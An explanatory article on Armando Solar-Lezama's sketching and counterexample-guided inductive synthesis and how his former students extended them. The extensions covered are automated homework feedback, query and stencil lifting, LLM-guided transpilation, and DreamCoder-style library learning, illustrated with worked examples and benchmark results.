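# Armando Solar-Lezama's students and the spread of program synthesis

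## Sketching, CEGIS and the MIT group where they were taught

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a given description of what it should do. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed two ideas that have shaped the field. In sketching, a programmer writes most of a program and leaves the difficult details blank, and software fills in the blanks. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, makes this practical through a loop of guessing and checking. Four people he advised or co-advised built on these ideas or the questions behind them. Rishabh Singh and Alvin Cheung worked on grading, spreadsheets and compilers, while Kevin Ellis and Jeevana Priya Inala combined synthesis with neural networks. More recently, researchers have built similar loops in which a language model generates the guesses.

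Solar-Lezama began this work at the University of California, Berkeley, under Rastislav Bodik, whose student list at the University of Washington includes him. He finished his doctorate in 2008 and joined MIT that year. There he started the Computer Aided Programming group, which he still leads, according to MIT CSAIL's *Solar-Lezama wins Robin Milner Young Researcher Award*. He is now associate director and chief operating officer of CSAIL, MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and has been Distinguished Professor of Computing since July 2023. SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave him the Milner award in 2024. In its citation, *Robin Milner Young Researcher Award*, SIGPLAN called program synthesis an old idea that he "reignited".

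### Specifications, sketches and holes

Every synthesizer needs a specification of what the program must do, which can be a logical formula, a set of tests or examples. In Sketch, the language and synthesizer that Solar-Lezama built for his doctorate, the specification is ordinary code. The programmer supplies either tests or a slow but clear reference program whose outputs the new program must match. In *Program sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2013) argues that this spares programmers from learning a separate formal notation.

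The programmer then writes a sketch, a partial program with a hole, written `??`, wherever a detail is missing. In the simplest example, the sketch computes `x * ??`, the specification requires `x + x`, and the synthesizer fills the hole with 2. A basic hole stands only for a constant, but constants can select between two statements, set the number of times a loop repeats, or supply the contents of a lookup table. For example, a programmer who wants to swap two words without a temporary variable may remember only that the trick takes three exclusive-or operations. The programmer can use three holes to leave open which variable each operation overwrites, and Sketch finds the right sequence in less than a second.

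Sketching was more awkward at first. *Programming by sketching for bit-streaming programs* (Solar-Lezama, Rabbah and colleagues, 2005) introduced StreamBit, a system that rewrote the specification step by step and required programmers to express their sketches as partial rewrite rules. One programmer used it to produce, in a single afternoon, a version of the DES cipher nearly as fast as the best public one. However, only one of StreamBit's creators could write non-trivial sketches. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) reported that problem and replaced the rules with search. The new synthesizer could consider any way of filling the holes in a sketch, because a checker would reject the wrong ones.

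### How CEGIS fills the holes

Let c stand for the values of all the holes together, and let P(x, c) mean that the program with those values behaves correctly on input x. The task is to find hole values c such that for all inputs x the program is correct:

∃c ∀x P(x, c)

Trying everything is hopeless. Even simple sketches can have 2³² possible inputs, and some have more than 2³⁰⁰ ways to fill the holes. Sketch relies on a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. Such solvers cope well with large searches, but they answer questions of the form "is there a value such that...?" and have no direct way to handle "for all x". CEGIS turns the problem into a series of questions that they can answer:

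1. Start with a small set of inputs, at first a single random one. Ask the solver for hole values that work on every input in the set. Since the set is finite, "for all" becomes a list of conditions joined by "and". If no values work, the sketch has no solution.
2. Fix those hole values and ask for an input on which the resulting program is wrong. If there is none, the program is finished.
3. If there is one, it is a counterexample. Add it to the set and go back to step 1.

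Each counterexample eliminates the candidate that failed along with every other candidate that would fail on the same input.

The 2006 paper has an example small enough to follow by hand. The task is to isolate the rightmost 0 of a word, which means outputting a word with a 1 in that position and 0s elsewhere. For the input 0001, the output is 0010. A fast solution uses the fact that adding 1 to a number turns the 1s at its right-hand end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1. Someone who half remembers this can write `~(x + a) & (x + b)`, with a and b as holes. `~` flips every bit, and `&` keeps only the bits that are 1 on both sides. On 4-bit words, with sums that wrap around at 16, there are 256 pairs (a, b) to consider.

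Suppose the first input is 0000, for which the answer should be 0001. The solver may propose a = 2 and b = 1. Then x + a is 0010, which flips to 1101, x + b is 0001, and the two combine to 0001, as required. On 0001, though, the same program computes 1100 & 0010, which is 0000 rather than 0010. The loop might continue like this:

| Inputs collected | Pairs still possible | Proposal | Result of the check |
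|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 27 | a = 2, b = 1 | wrong on 0001: 0000 instead of 0010 |
| 0000, 0001 | 9 | a = 4, b = 1 | wrong on 0100: 0101 instead of 0001 |
| 0000, 0001, 0100 | 5 | a = 0, b = 1 | correct on all 16 inputs |

The last row involves some luck, because five pairs fit the three inputs and a solver that chose a = 8 and b = 1 instead would need at least one more round. (The input 0111 would rule out all four wrong pairs at once.) The first input alone removes 229 of the 256 pairs. That is close to the usual rate in *Program Synthesis*, the University of Washington's overview of Bodik's project, where one input rules out about 90% of incorrect candidates. On 32-bit words, Sketch finds the same answer, `~x & (x + 1)`, in less than a second.

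### When a few inputs are enough

CEGIS is fast only if a few inputs are usually enough to determine the answer. Solar-Lezama calls this the bounded observation hypothesis, and it is an empirical claim about the sketches people write, not a theorem. His example is a routine that removes an item from a linked list. There are endless possible lists, but a version that can remove an item from the middle, the head, the tail and a list of one item will probably work on all of them.

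Solar-Lezama's own measurements support the hypothesis. Across 30 test problems, the number of rounds was mostly small and varied little when he reran a problem from a different random start. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of distinct candidates, as expected if each input removes a fixed fraction of them. CEGIS also did well against general-purpose solvers for formulas that mix "there exists" and "for all". Sketch solved the hardest of four comparison problems in 257 seconds, while one competition-winning solver had not finished after 20 minutes and another ran out of memory. But Solar-Lezama picked his benchmarks from problems that Sketch could solve within 15 minutes, so they can't be used to estimate how often the hypothesis fails in practice.

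CEGIS works best when a wrong program is wrong on many inputs, and can fail otherwise. If a sketch asks for 4-bit addition as a single table, each input reveals only one entry, so the loop has to go through every input. Solar-Lezama (2018) gives a starker case in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, the notes for his MIT course, where the task is to find a constant c such that x never equals y + c. No such constant exists, but each counterexample rules out only the value x − y, so with 32-bit numbers the loop would need about four billion rounds to establish that.

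The guarantee is also limited, because Sketch checks a candidate only on inputs up to a set size. For programs on fixed-size words, such as the bit trick above, this covers every input, so the result is fully proved. For most of Solar-Lezama's integer benchmarks, however, the checker tried only values from 0 to 8. The programs it accepted were correct beyond that range too, but he knew this only because he had examined them by hand.

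No checker can make up for a poor specification, either. The course notes show that even sorting is hard to specify. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, then 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 is an acceptable way to sort 3, 2, 4, 2, 1.

### The AES cipher

The largest test in the 2006 paper was the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. Fast versions replace most of each encryption round with table lookups. Programmers normally work out the tables with some algebra and generate them with a separate script. Solar-Lezama and his co-authors transcribed the official standard as their reference program, wrote a short sketch of the fast version, and left four tables of 256 entries as holes, for a total of 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants, or 32,768 bits.

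The solver filled them in about an hour, or 79 minutes if the listed solving times are added up. The loop ran for 655 rounds, far more than usual, because each input helped settle only a few table entries. Still, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík pointed out in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (2008) that it had examined only 655 of 2²⁵⁶ inputs. The introduction to the 2013 article gives the result as over 1,024 constants after only 600 candidates. This appears to be a looser description of the same run, since the case study later in the article again gives 655 rounds.

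The finished code was less than 10% slower than the hand-tuned version in OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, and over 900 times faster than the reference program. This is strong evidence that CEGIS could handle a real piece of software, though one whose overall design people already knew. It doesn't establish whether sketching saves programmers time. Solar-Lezama called the lack of user studies one of the "great omissions" of his work, and noted that people can find a faulty sketch harder to debug than a faulty program.

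### Whose ideas they were

Solar-Lezama invented CEGIS with the four co-authors of his 2006 paper: Liviu Tancau, Bodik and Sanjit Seshia, all at Berkeley, and Vijay Saraswat of IBM. In a 2008 paper, he, Christopher Jones and Bodik named the method and put it in its general form. They stressed that any checker will do if it can produce a concrete counterexample. They replaced the SAT-based checker with SPIN, an existing tool for finding errors in programs whose parts run at the same time. With it they synthesized, among other things, a queue that several processes can use at once without locks. In one case the loop found a correct version among more than 100 million candidates in about 50 minutes.

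The papers acknowledge the earlier work that CEGIS builds on. The closest is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which Edmund Clarke and colleagues developed for verification. In that method, a checker works on a simplified model of a system, and each false alarm shows where the model needs more detail. In CEGIS, the small set of inputs serves as the simplified model. Inferring programs from examples goes back to E. Mark Gold's work on language learning and Ehud Shapiro's on debugging. Others had already used SAT solvers to find bugs, and Ranjan and colleagues had paired two solvers, one proposing and one checking, for the same kind of two-part logical problem. The 2006 paper added the step of feeding each failing input back as a new constraint on the whole space of programs.

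### The group and its alumni

MIT CSAIL has an undated alumni page for the group with 23 names. Ten of them are at universities or colleges, ten are at companies or research organizations, and three have no affiliation. The page does not separate students from postdoctoral researchers. For the people who matter most here, the ties were these:

| Person | Tie to Solar-Lezama | Post on the alumni page |
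|---|---|---|
| Rishabh Singh | doctoral student | Google Brain |
| Jeevana Priya Inala | doctoral student | Microsoft Research |
| Jean Yang | doctoral student | Akita Software |
| Alvin Cheung | doctoral student, co-advised with Samuel Madden | University of Washington |
| Kevin Ellis | doctoral student, co-advised with Joshua Tenenbaum | Cornell |
| Maxwell Nye | doctoral student, co-advised with Tenenbaum | not on the page |
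| Nadia Polikarpova | postdoctoral researcher | University of California, San Diego |
| Osbert Bastani | postdoctoral researcher | University of Pennsylvania |

Some of these positions are out of date. Cheung has moved to Berkeley, Google merged Google Brain into Google DeepMind in 2023, and the software company Postman bought Akita the same year.

Some members of the group worked on topics other than sketching. Polikarpova uses types, the labels that describe what kind of data a program handles, to steer the search for programs. Bastani works on machine learning systems whose behaviour people can verify. Yang designed Jeeves, a language that enforces privacy rules automatically. Zenna Tavares, whom the alumni page lists at Columbia University, works on programming languages for probabilistic and causal reasoning. Nye studied language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer.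 Some alumni still work with Solar-Lezama. BibBase lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Polikarpova, Ivan Kuraj and Jack Feser.

The ideas also spread through teaching. *Beyond Verification*, a set of 2015 lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, includes a diagram of the CEGIS loop with the note "Insert your favorite checker here". Xiaokang Qiu, a group alumnus now at Purdue University, uses Solar-Lezama's slides in *Constraint-Based Synthesis*. A spring 2026 course at the University of Washington covers the loop with an example in which two counterexamples are enough to identify the right program among 243.

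### Three kinds of influence

Solar-Lezama's work can influence other work in several ways. The most direct is when a system is built on Sketch or CEGIS, and so has an identifiable component that came from him. MIT News described Sketch as not yet friendly enough for everyday programmers but already useful as the basis for other MIT tools.

A former student may instead pursue the same questions by other methods, as Ellis did when he trained neural networks to guide the search for programs. An adviser may well have influenced the choice of problem, but other teachers and co-authors influenced it too, and the fact that both worked at MIT does not show that the method came from the adviser.

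Finally, people with no personal tie to Solar-Lezama may reuse the loop. In an early example from his 2013 article, Christoph Wintersteiger and colleagues built a similar loop into a general-purpose logic solver, inspired by two other teams that Solar-Lezama's work had influenced. Citations and acknowledgments are better evidence of such influence than resemblance, since Ranjan and colleagues were using one solver to propose and another to check before Sketch existed.

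## Rishabh Singh and Alvin Cheung: grading, spreadsheets and compilers

Rishabh Singh and Alvin Cheung built systems on Sketch as doctoral students, and both later worked without it. Singh used Sketch to correct programming homework, but he did his spreadsheet work with a second adviser, using a different algorithm. Cheung used Sketch to turn slow loops into database queries. He has since replaced it with another synthesizer, and his most recent system uses a language model to generate guesses.

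### Autograder

Students in large online programming courses usually learn only which tests their program failed, and beginners often can't work back from a failed test to the mistake. *Automated Feedback Generation for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Singh, Gulwani and Solar-Lezama, 2013) describes a tool, known as Autograder, that tells students which lines to change. It needs a correct solution from the instructor and a list of rules for correcting common errors. Autograder turns the student's program into a sketch, with a hole wherever a rule applies. Sketch fills each hole with either the original code or the correction, using the instructor's solution as the specification.

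One exercise in MITx's introductory Python course asked for the derivative of a polynomial, given as a list of coefficients. The list [2, −3, 1, 4] stands for 2 − 3x + x² + 4x³, so the answer is [−3, 2, 12]. For a constant, the answer should be [0]. This is a simplified version of one student's attempt:

```
def deriv(p):
    out = []
    if len(p) == 1:
        return out
    for i in range(0, len(p)):
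        out.append(p[i] * i)
    return out
```

The student's program returns an empty list for a constant, and it puts an extra 0 at the front of every other answer because the loop starts at position 0. Suppose the instructor has written two rules: `return a` may become `return [0]`, and `range(a, b)` may become `range(a + 1, b)`. The rules apply in three places, which gives eight candidate programs. The input [5] forces a change to the first `return` and leaves four candidates. The input [2, −3, 1, 4] eliminates three more. The remaining program returns [0] for a constant, starts the loop at 1 and leaves the last line unchanged.

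The student's real program also skipped zero coefficients, so it needed a third change. The student had asked for help on the course forum and tried to follow the advice, but then got an extra 0 in front of every answer and no reply to a second question. A fuller set of rules gave more than 10 million candidate fixes, and Autograder found the three changes in about 40 seconds.

Several sets of changes may repair the same program, and a student should see the smallest. Singh and colleagues therefore extended CEGIS to count changes. If the loop finds a correct program with four changes, it adds the condition that there must be fewer than four and searches again. When no program meets the latest condition, it returns the last correct one.

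They tested the tool on 13 exercises from the MIT and MITx versions of the course and three in C#. It corrected 8,650 of 13,477 incorrect submissions, or 64%, in about 10 seconds each on average. The rate ranged from 31% for an exercise on evaluating a polynomial to 85% for one on differentiating it. Students make many of the same mistakes, so a single extra rule could fix hundreds of submissions. But someone had to write the rules for each exercise, and those for the differentiation exercise worked less well on others.

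"Corrected" here means only that the programs matched when Sketch compared them on 4-bit integers and lists of up to four items. For the derivative exercise, that was still more than 65,000 inputs, while the course itself used ten tests. The evaluation used submissions that students had already made, so it can't show whether the feedback would have helped them learn.

Some of the programs that Autograder could not fix were empty or did nothing relevant. Others used Python features that it didn't support, and fewer than 5% of attempts ran past the four-minute limit. The more interesting failures were conceptual. In the polynomial exercise, 260 of the 541 incorrect programs looked up a coefficient's position with a function that returns the position of its first occurrence, which fails when two coefficients are equal. Small local corrections can't repair these programs. Autograder also checked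 only what a program computes, so it couldn't enforce a requirement such as "use recursion" and would have accepted bubble sort in place of merge sort.

### FlashFill and the turn to neural networks

FlashFill, a feature introduced in Microsoft Excel 2013, infers a text transformation from examples. If a user types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", it can fill in the rest of the column. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research devised the core algorithm, which does not use CEGIS. It builds a compact representation of all the programs in a small text-processing language that fit the examples, then ranks them and runs the best one. The ranking matters because many programs fit a single example. Here, one program might take the first letter of each name and add a period, while another might write "A." in every row.

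Singh's CV lists Gulwani as his adviser alongside Solar-Lezama, and includes three summer internships under Gulwani. In 2011 he worked on transformations that look up values in tables, and in 2012 he used machine learning to rank FlashFill's programs. He was also the third author, after Gulwani and William Harris, of a 2012 article on manipulating spreadsheet data by example. Journalists were already reviewing FlashFill by July 2012, while Singh was still on his last internship. This suggests that he helped to improve and extend FlashFill, and that most of the credit for it belongs to Gulwani. Solar-Lezama did not co-write the 2012 article, but he later wrote a paper with both of them on converting spreadsheet data types by example.

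Singh joined Microsoft Research in 2014, and by 2016 he was working on neural networks that write programs. RobustFill, which he published in 2017 with Jacob Devlin and four others, trained a network to produce text-processing programs from examples that may contain errors. If a method must fit every example, one typing mistake can rule out the program the user wanted. RobustFill used neither Sketch nor CEGIS. Before moving to Google Brain, Singh supervised Jeevana Priya Inala as an intern, and the two wrote a paper on combining web data with spreadsheets.

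### Turning a loop into a database query

Cheung works mainly on verified lifting, which means finding a short, high-level description of existing code and proving that it matches the code. A compiler can then turn the description into faster code. He developed the method at MIT with Solar-Lezama and his other adviser, the database researcher Samuel Madden.

Their first target was web applications that keep their data in a database. Popular libraries let Java programmers treat database records as ordinary objects, which makes it easy to write a loop that fetches every record and throws most of them away. The database could do the filtering much faster if it received the right query. Cheung, Solar-Lezama and Madden (2013), in *Optimizing Database-Backed Applications with Query Synthesis*, presented a system called QBS that finds such loops and writes the queries. One of their test cases lists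 the unfinished projects in a project-management application. In simplified form, the loop looks like this:

```
result = []
i = 0
while i < len(projects):
    if not projects[i].finished:
        result.append(projects[i])
    i = i + 1
```

A single query in SQL, the standard database language, can replace it:

```
SELECT * FROM projects WHERE finished = FALSE
```

(QBS also adds an `ORDER BY` clause, because the rest of the program may depend on the order of the records.)

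Proving that the two agree for a table of any size takes a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass of the loop. Here, with n projects in the table, the invariant is that i is at most n and `result` contains exactly the unfinished projects among the first i, in their original order. Call this statement I(i, result). The proof has three conditions:

1. **It is true at the start.** I(0, [ ]) holds, since there are no unfinished projects among the first zero.
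2. **Each pass preserves it.** If I(i, result) holds and i < n, the pass adds the next project if it is unfinished and otherwise leaves the list alone. In both cases the statement now holds for i + 1.
3. **It implies the result at the end.** If I(i, result) holds and the loop has stopped, then i ≥ n. Since i is also at most n, the two are equal, and `result` contains all the unfinished projects, which is what the query returns.

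Checking these conditions is routine for a theorem prover that has both the query and the invariant. QBS starts with neither, so it treats both as holes:

∃ query, invariant ∀ program states: the three conditions hold

This has the same form as a sketching problem, so QBS gives it to Sketch. The system uses the code to generate templates for the missing expressions, starting with simple ones and adding more operators if Sketch finds no solution. Some loops had around 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. The search is easier because the invariant need only be strong enough to prove this particular query correct.

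Sketch uses CEGIS to find a query and an invariant that work on small tables, and then a separate prover, Z3, tries to prove that they work on all tables. Without that proof, QBS could accept a wrong query. For example, if a loop returns only the first 100 records but Sketch has only checked tables of up to 10 records, a query that returns the whole table will look correct. When Z3 can't prove a candidate, QBS tries again with larger tables or more complex expressions.

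Cheung and colleagues ran QBS on two open-source Java applications totaling about 120,000 lines of code. It translated 33 of the 49 distinct pieces of database code it identified, taking 2.1 minutes on average and never more than five. It rejected nine, including some that changed the database, and found no query for the other seven. They timed a few of the translated pieces on databases of different sizes. The page of unfinished projects loaded faster with the new version at every size. The gain was larger for code that matched users with their roles, because the database could use an index where the Java code compared every pair. For a page that only needed to count users, the query was faster by several orders of magnitude.

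### Scientific code and Photoshop

Stencil computations, which are common in physical simulations and image processing, update each point of a grid from the values around it. Programmers often tune them by hand for one kind of machine, and the tuning hides what the code computes. *Verified Lifting of Stencil Computations* (Kamil, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes STNG, a system that recovers the underlying formula from old Fortran code and translates it into Halide. Halide is a domain-specific language (a small language made for one kind of task) with a compiler that can optimize the formula for different machines. Solar-Lezama was a co-author, and STNG again used Sketch to guess the formula and Z3 to prove that it matched the code.

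The invariants were much larger than those for database code, so STNG first narrowed the search by running each loop on a small grid with symbols in place of numbers. In one example, it found that the output at (6, 3) was b[5, 3] + b[6, 3] and the output at (4, 2) was b[3, 2] + b[4, 2]. Both outputs are sums of two entries of b, so STNG kept that structure and left the positions as holes. During the search, it also replaced floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers modulo 7, which are far easier for the solver. Any wrong guess from this shortcut would fail the final proof, which used real numbers.

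STNG translated 77 of the 88 stencils it identified, though six of them needed a hint from a programmer. It couldn't handle loops with conditional statements, and the hardest problem took 17 hours. All the translated loops ran faster, by factors of 1.8 to 24, with a median of 4.1. Some of that gain presumably came from using all 24 processor cores of the test machine. But with the same cores available, Intel's compiler, set to parallelize the original Fortran automatically, had a median speedup of 1.0, which means no gain.

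The recovered formulas were useful even without Halide. On some heavily hand-tuned loops, the Intel compiler produced code about 10,000 times slower than the baseline. When Kamil and colleagues instead gave it plain C++ generated from the formulas, the compiled code ran up to nine times faster than the baseline.

The clearest industrial use came from Dexter, a later system that translates image-processing code from C into Halide. It searches in stages, first working out which points the code processes and in what order, then the computation itself. In a final report to the US Department of Energy, *Using Verified Lifting to Optimize Legacy Stencil Codes*, Cheung writes that Adobe Photoshop has shipped with code compiled by Dexter since 2020. Cheung's student Maaz Ahmad led the work on Dexter, with Cheung and two others as co-authors. Solar-Lezama was not a co-author, and his connection to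 Dexter is through the method he had helped to develop. Ahmad and Cheung also built Casper, which translates ordinary Java into programs for Spark, a system that spreads large data-processing jobs over many computers.

### Lifting without Sketch

Each of these compilers handled one kind of translation and took much work to build. *Building Code Transpilers for Domain-Specific Languages Using Program Synthesis* (Bhatia, Kohli and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaLift, a framework for making new ones, developed under Cheung at Berkeley. A developer describes what the target language's operations do and which programs to search, and MetaLift supplies the synthesizer and the prover. Three compilers made with MetaLift could translate many of the test programs from earlier work and took far less code to build.

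MetaLift searches with Rosette, a system by Emina Torlak and Rastislav Bodik, who was Solar-Lezama's doctoral adviser. *Tenspiler* (Qiu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that also searches with Rosette and is designed for the array operations used in machine learning and image processing. Both systems dropped Sketch but kept the division between a search over small inputs and a proof for all inputs. Tenspiler uses the solver cvc5 for the proof.

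Tenspiler lifts C++ or Python loops into a small language of array operations, then uses simple rules to translate the result for any of six targets, including PyTorch and two specialized chips. Adding Apple's MLX framework took fewer than 200 lines of code. Across ten benchmark suites, the translated computations ran 105 times faster on average than optimized sequential code. When Qiu and colleagues measured the whole execution, which better reflects what a user would notice, the average speedup was 9.65 times.

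### A language model makes the guesses

Even with a shared framework, someone still had to tell the synthesizer where to search. Bhatia, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Code Transpilation with LLMs*, used GPT-4 for this. Their system, LLMLift, gives the model the original code and Python definitions of the operations it may use. The model writes a description of the code in terms of those operations, then proposes the loop invariants in a separate step. They chose Python because language models are trained on far more of it than of specialized languages. A parser rejects any answer that uses other operations, and a prover checks the rest in the usual way, so the guarantee doesn't depend on trusting the model. Once the proof succeeds, hand-written rules convert the description into the target language.

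Bhatia and colleagues compared LLMLift with earlier tools on four kinds of translation:

| Target | Earlier tool | Solved by earlier tool | Solved by LLMLift | Average time, earlier tool and LLMLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | MetaLift | 40 of 45 | 44 of 45 | 3 minutes; under 1 minute |
| Network switches | MetaLift | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 seconds; 2 seconds |
| TACO (array computations) | C2TACO | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 | 41 seconds; 2 seconds |
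| Tenspiler's array language | Tenspiler | 23 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 115 seconds; 96 seconds |

LLMLift solved only slightly more problems than the earlier tools, partly because those tools already did well on these tests. The larger benefit was that it took less human effort. The earlier tools each needed 1,000 lines or more to describe or speed up the search, while about 100 lines of prompt were enough for TACO. Without its hand-written optimizations, Tenspiler solved only five of its 23 problems within an hour. LLMLift also handled long expressions better. On ten artificial problems that were longer than usual, C2TACO solved none in 90 minutes each, while LLMLift solved them all in less than two seconds.

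LLMLift follows CEGIS less closely than the earlier systems do. In the conference version of the paper, Bhatia and colleagues describe it as an instance of a more general method in which the checker need not return counterexamples. Their prover returns only yes or no. After a failure, the system adds the rejected description to the prompt and asks the model for a different one. Unlike a counterexample, a rejection eliminates only one description. That description may be correct, because LLMLift discards a description if the model can't find invariants that prove it. The system makes at most 50 requests for descriptions and 10 for the invariants of each, so the method can work only if the model's first few guesses are already close.

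## Kevin Ellis and Jeevana Priya Inala: combining synthesis with neural networks

Kevin Ellis and Jeevana Priya Inala were combining neural networks with program synthesis before language models could write much useful code. Ellis trained networks to guide the search for programs, and Inala used networks as an intermediate step in producing programs that control robots. This field, called neurosymbolic programming, covers both programs with neural parts and the use of networks to find ordinary programs.

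### The case for combining them

*Neurosymbolic Programming* (2021), by Chaudhuri, Ellis, Singh, Solar-Lezama and two others, gives the reasons for combining program synthesis with neural networks. Neural networks can learn from raw data such as images, but they usually need a lot of it, and people struggle to explain what a network has learned or to reuse one part of it. Programs are easier to read, check and reuse, and a short program that fits a few examples often works on new ones too.

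In some systems the two work side by side. To decide whether a photograph shows a cat on a table, a network can locate the cat and the table, and a line of code can check that one is above the other. In others, the network helps only during learning, and the result is pure code. One example in the survey controls the accelerator of a simulated race car. A system called Propel discovered the program, which amounts to this:

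```
if -0.011 < angle < 0.011:
    target = 0.45
else:
    target = 0.39
```

Here `angle` measures how well the car lines up with the track, and a standard feedback controller adjusts the accelerator to bring the engine to the target speed. An engineer can see at once that the car speeds up when it points straight ahead.

The main objection is that search scales badly. The number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length that automatic search tends to find only small ones. Someone also has to design a language that is expressive enough to include the right program but restrictive enough to keep the search manageable and make it less likely to turn up a program that fits the examples by accident.

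Chaudhuri and colleagues accept both points. They hope that parallel hardware and neural guidance will speed up the search, and they suggest programs in which a little code connects a few large networks. Such programs are easier to learn but lose some of the advantages of code. A system could learn the language from data, as Ellis had tried to do with DreamCoder.

### DreamCoder

In the abstract of a workshop talk, *Growing generalizable, interpretable knowledge with wake-sleep program learning*, Ellis named the design of the language and the search through it as two challenges, and proposed learning both together. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe the full system. It starts with a basic language and typically 100 to 200 problems, most of them specified by a few examples, and repeats three steps:

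1. Search for programs that solve the problems, trying first the ones to which a neural network gives the highest probability.
2. Look for code that the solutions have in common, and add it to a library as new functions.
3. Train the network to predict which functions a problem will need. Half of the training problems are ones the system has already solved. It invents the other half by running random programs built from the library.

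Ellis and colleagues call the first step waking, the other two sleep, and the invented problems "dreams". The network needs the dreams because a couple of hundred real problems are too few to train it.

The second step is library learning. Suppose the system has found two programs, one that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number:

```
def double_all(xs):
    if xs == []:
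        return []
    return [xs[0] + xs[0]] + double_all(xs[1:])

def decrement_all(xs):
    if xs == []:
        return []
    return [xs[0] - 1] + decrement_all(xs[1:])
```

The two look alike, but there is no block of code that could simply be copied out of both. The system first has to rewrite `xs[0] + xs[0]` as a doubling function applied to `xs[0]`, and do the same for the subtraction. Then it can extract what they share:

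```
def map(f, xs):
    if xs == []:
        return []
    return [f(xs[0])] + map(f, xs[1:])
```

This is `map`, a standard tool of functional programming that applies any function f to every item in a list. With `map`, each original program takes one line, as would a program that squares every number. The hard part is finding the right rewriting among about 10¹⁴ candidates for programs like these. In the conference version of *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) show how to represent them all in a graph with a million nodes, which takes minutes to build, whereas listing the candidates one by one would take centuries.

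To decide which programs and functions to keep, DreamCoder uses Bayes' rule. For a program ρ, a problem x and a library L:

P(ρ | x, L) ∝ P(x | ρ) × P(ρ | L)

When a problem consists of inputs and outputs, the first factor is 1 if the program produces the right output for every input and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor is larger for programs that are short when written with the library. A new function is therefore worth adding if it shortens the solutions by more than it lengthens the library.

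The difficulty of the search is roughly b^d, where b is the number of plausible choices at each step and d is the length of the program. A larger library raises b but lowers d, and the network then lowers b by ruling out unlikely choices. In one run, DreamCoder learned to sort a list with five function calls, by repeatedly taking the next largest element. The same program needs 32 calls in the original language. With ten choices at each step, there would be 10³² programs of that length. If the library added 20 functions, there would be 30 choices at each step, but only about 24 million five-call programs.

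### What DreamCoder could solve

Ellis and colleagues tested the system on eight kinds of problem: list processing, text editing, drawing, building block towers, text patterns, fitting curves, physics equations and basic recursive programming. These are some of the results:

| Problems | Solved by DreamCoder | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 108 text-editing problems | 79.6% | 3.7% before learning |
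| Drawings and block towers not used in training | nearly 100% | at most 60% without either the library or the network |
| 60 physics laws and identities | 84.3% on average, 93.3% in the best of five runs | 81.1% on average for EC2, an earlier version |
| 20 basic programming tasks | all 20 | EC2 failed on the harder ones |

The drawing and tower results are the strongest evidence that the library and the network help each other. On text editing, DreamCoder did about as well as CVC4, the best solver in a 2017 competition. Given the same computing time, DreamCoder solved 84.3% of the problems and CVC4 solved 82.4%.

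In the physics experiment, DreamCoder found formulas for numerical data that already obeyed textbook equations, which is a more modest result than discovering laws from laboratory measurements. The 93.3% is the share of those equations it solved while learning, not a score on new ones. Still, it started with only arithmetic and basic list functions, and it built up vector operations and then an inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electric force.

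Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. The basic programming tasks took five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, because DreamCoder began with little more than the primitives of 1959 Lisp. It reinvented `map` and other standard functions. Ellis and colleagues switched the network off for this experiment, so these results came from the library.

### Two advisers, two traditions

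Ellis got the idea of learning as Bayesian inference over programs from Joshua Tenenbaum, the MIT cognitive scientist who co-advised him. Tenenbaum had co-written a 2013 paper on a system that alternated between solving problems and extracting reusable code. The division between a library of explicit concepts and a network that guides their use also resembles psychologists' accounts of human expertise. The cycle of waking and sleep goes back to a 1995 algorithm by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues.

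DreamCoder handles huge sets of programs using methods from program synthesis. Its graph of rewritings draws on data structures from program analysis and from tools such as FlashFill. It does not use Sketch or CEGIS, and it tests each program on a fixed set of examples instead of searching for counterexamples. But Ellis and colleagues credit sketching with the broader lesson that learning everything from scratch is wasteful, so people should supply a useful starting structure and leave the rest to the machine. DreamCoder's starting structure is a set of basic operations that its designers chose for many problems, whereas a sketch outlines a single program.

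Ellis later moved to Cornell, but he continued to work with both advisers. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, present Stitch, a much faster way to build a library. Tenenbaum, Ellis and Solar-Lezama were the last three authors. Stitch starts with a template that is mostly holes and fills it in while checking where it still fits. Take these three expressions, simplified from the paper:

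```
3 + (2 + 4) * 2
3 + 4 * (3 + x)
2 * (3 + x * (2 + 1))
```

The template `3 + ??` fits in four places, including the `3 + x` inside the second expression. Filling it in as `3 + a * b` leaves three places, but captures more of the code at each. A more detailed version of a template fits only where the simpler one does. Stitch can therefore calculate the most code that any version of a template could save, and abandon the template if a function it has already found saves more.

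Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's library learner and used about a hundredth of the memory, while producing libraries of similar quality. It processed collections of a few hundred long programs in seconds or minutes, while DreamCoder's method could not handle even the simplest of these collections. One reason is that Stitch compares programs as they are written, while DreamCoder also considers ways of rewriting them. Rewriting can reveal functions that a direct comparison misses, and Bowers and colleagues found that the two approaches complement each other.

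### Ellis and language models

A language model trained on human code has learned many useful functions and which ones tend to go together. Ellis's group applied such models to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a transformation from a few pairs of colored grids and apply it to a new grid. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), they trained one model to write a Python program for the transformation and another to produce the new grid directly. The two models solved different puzzles. Programs were better for exact calculations and for combining several ideas, while direct answers were better for patterns that are easy to see but hard to define.

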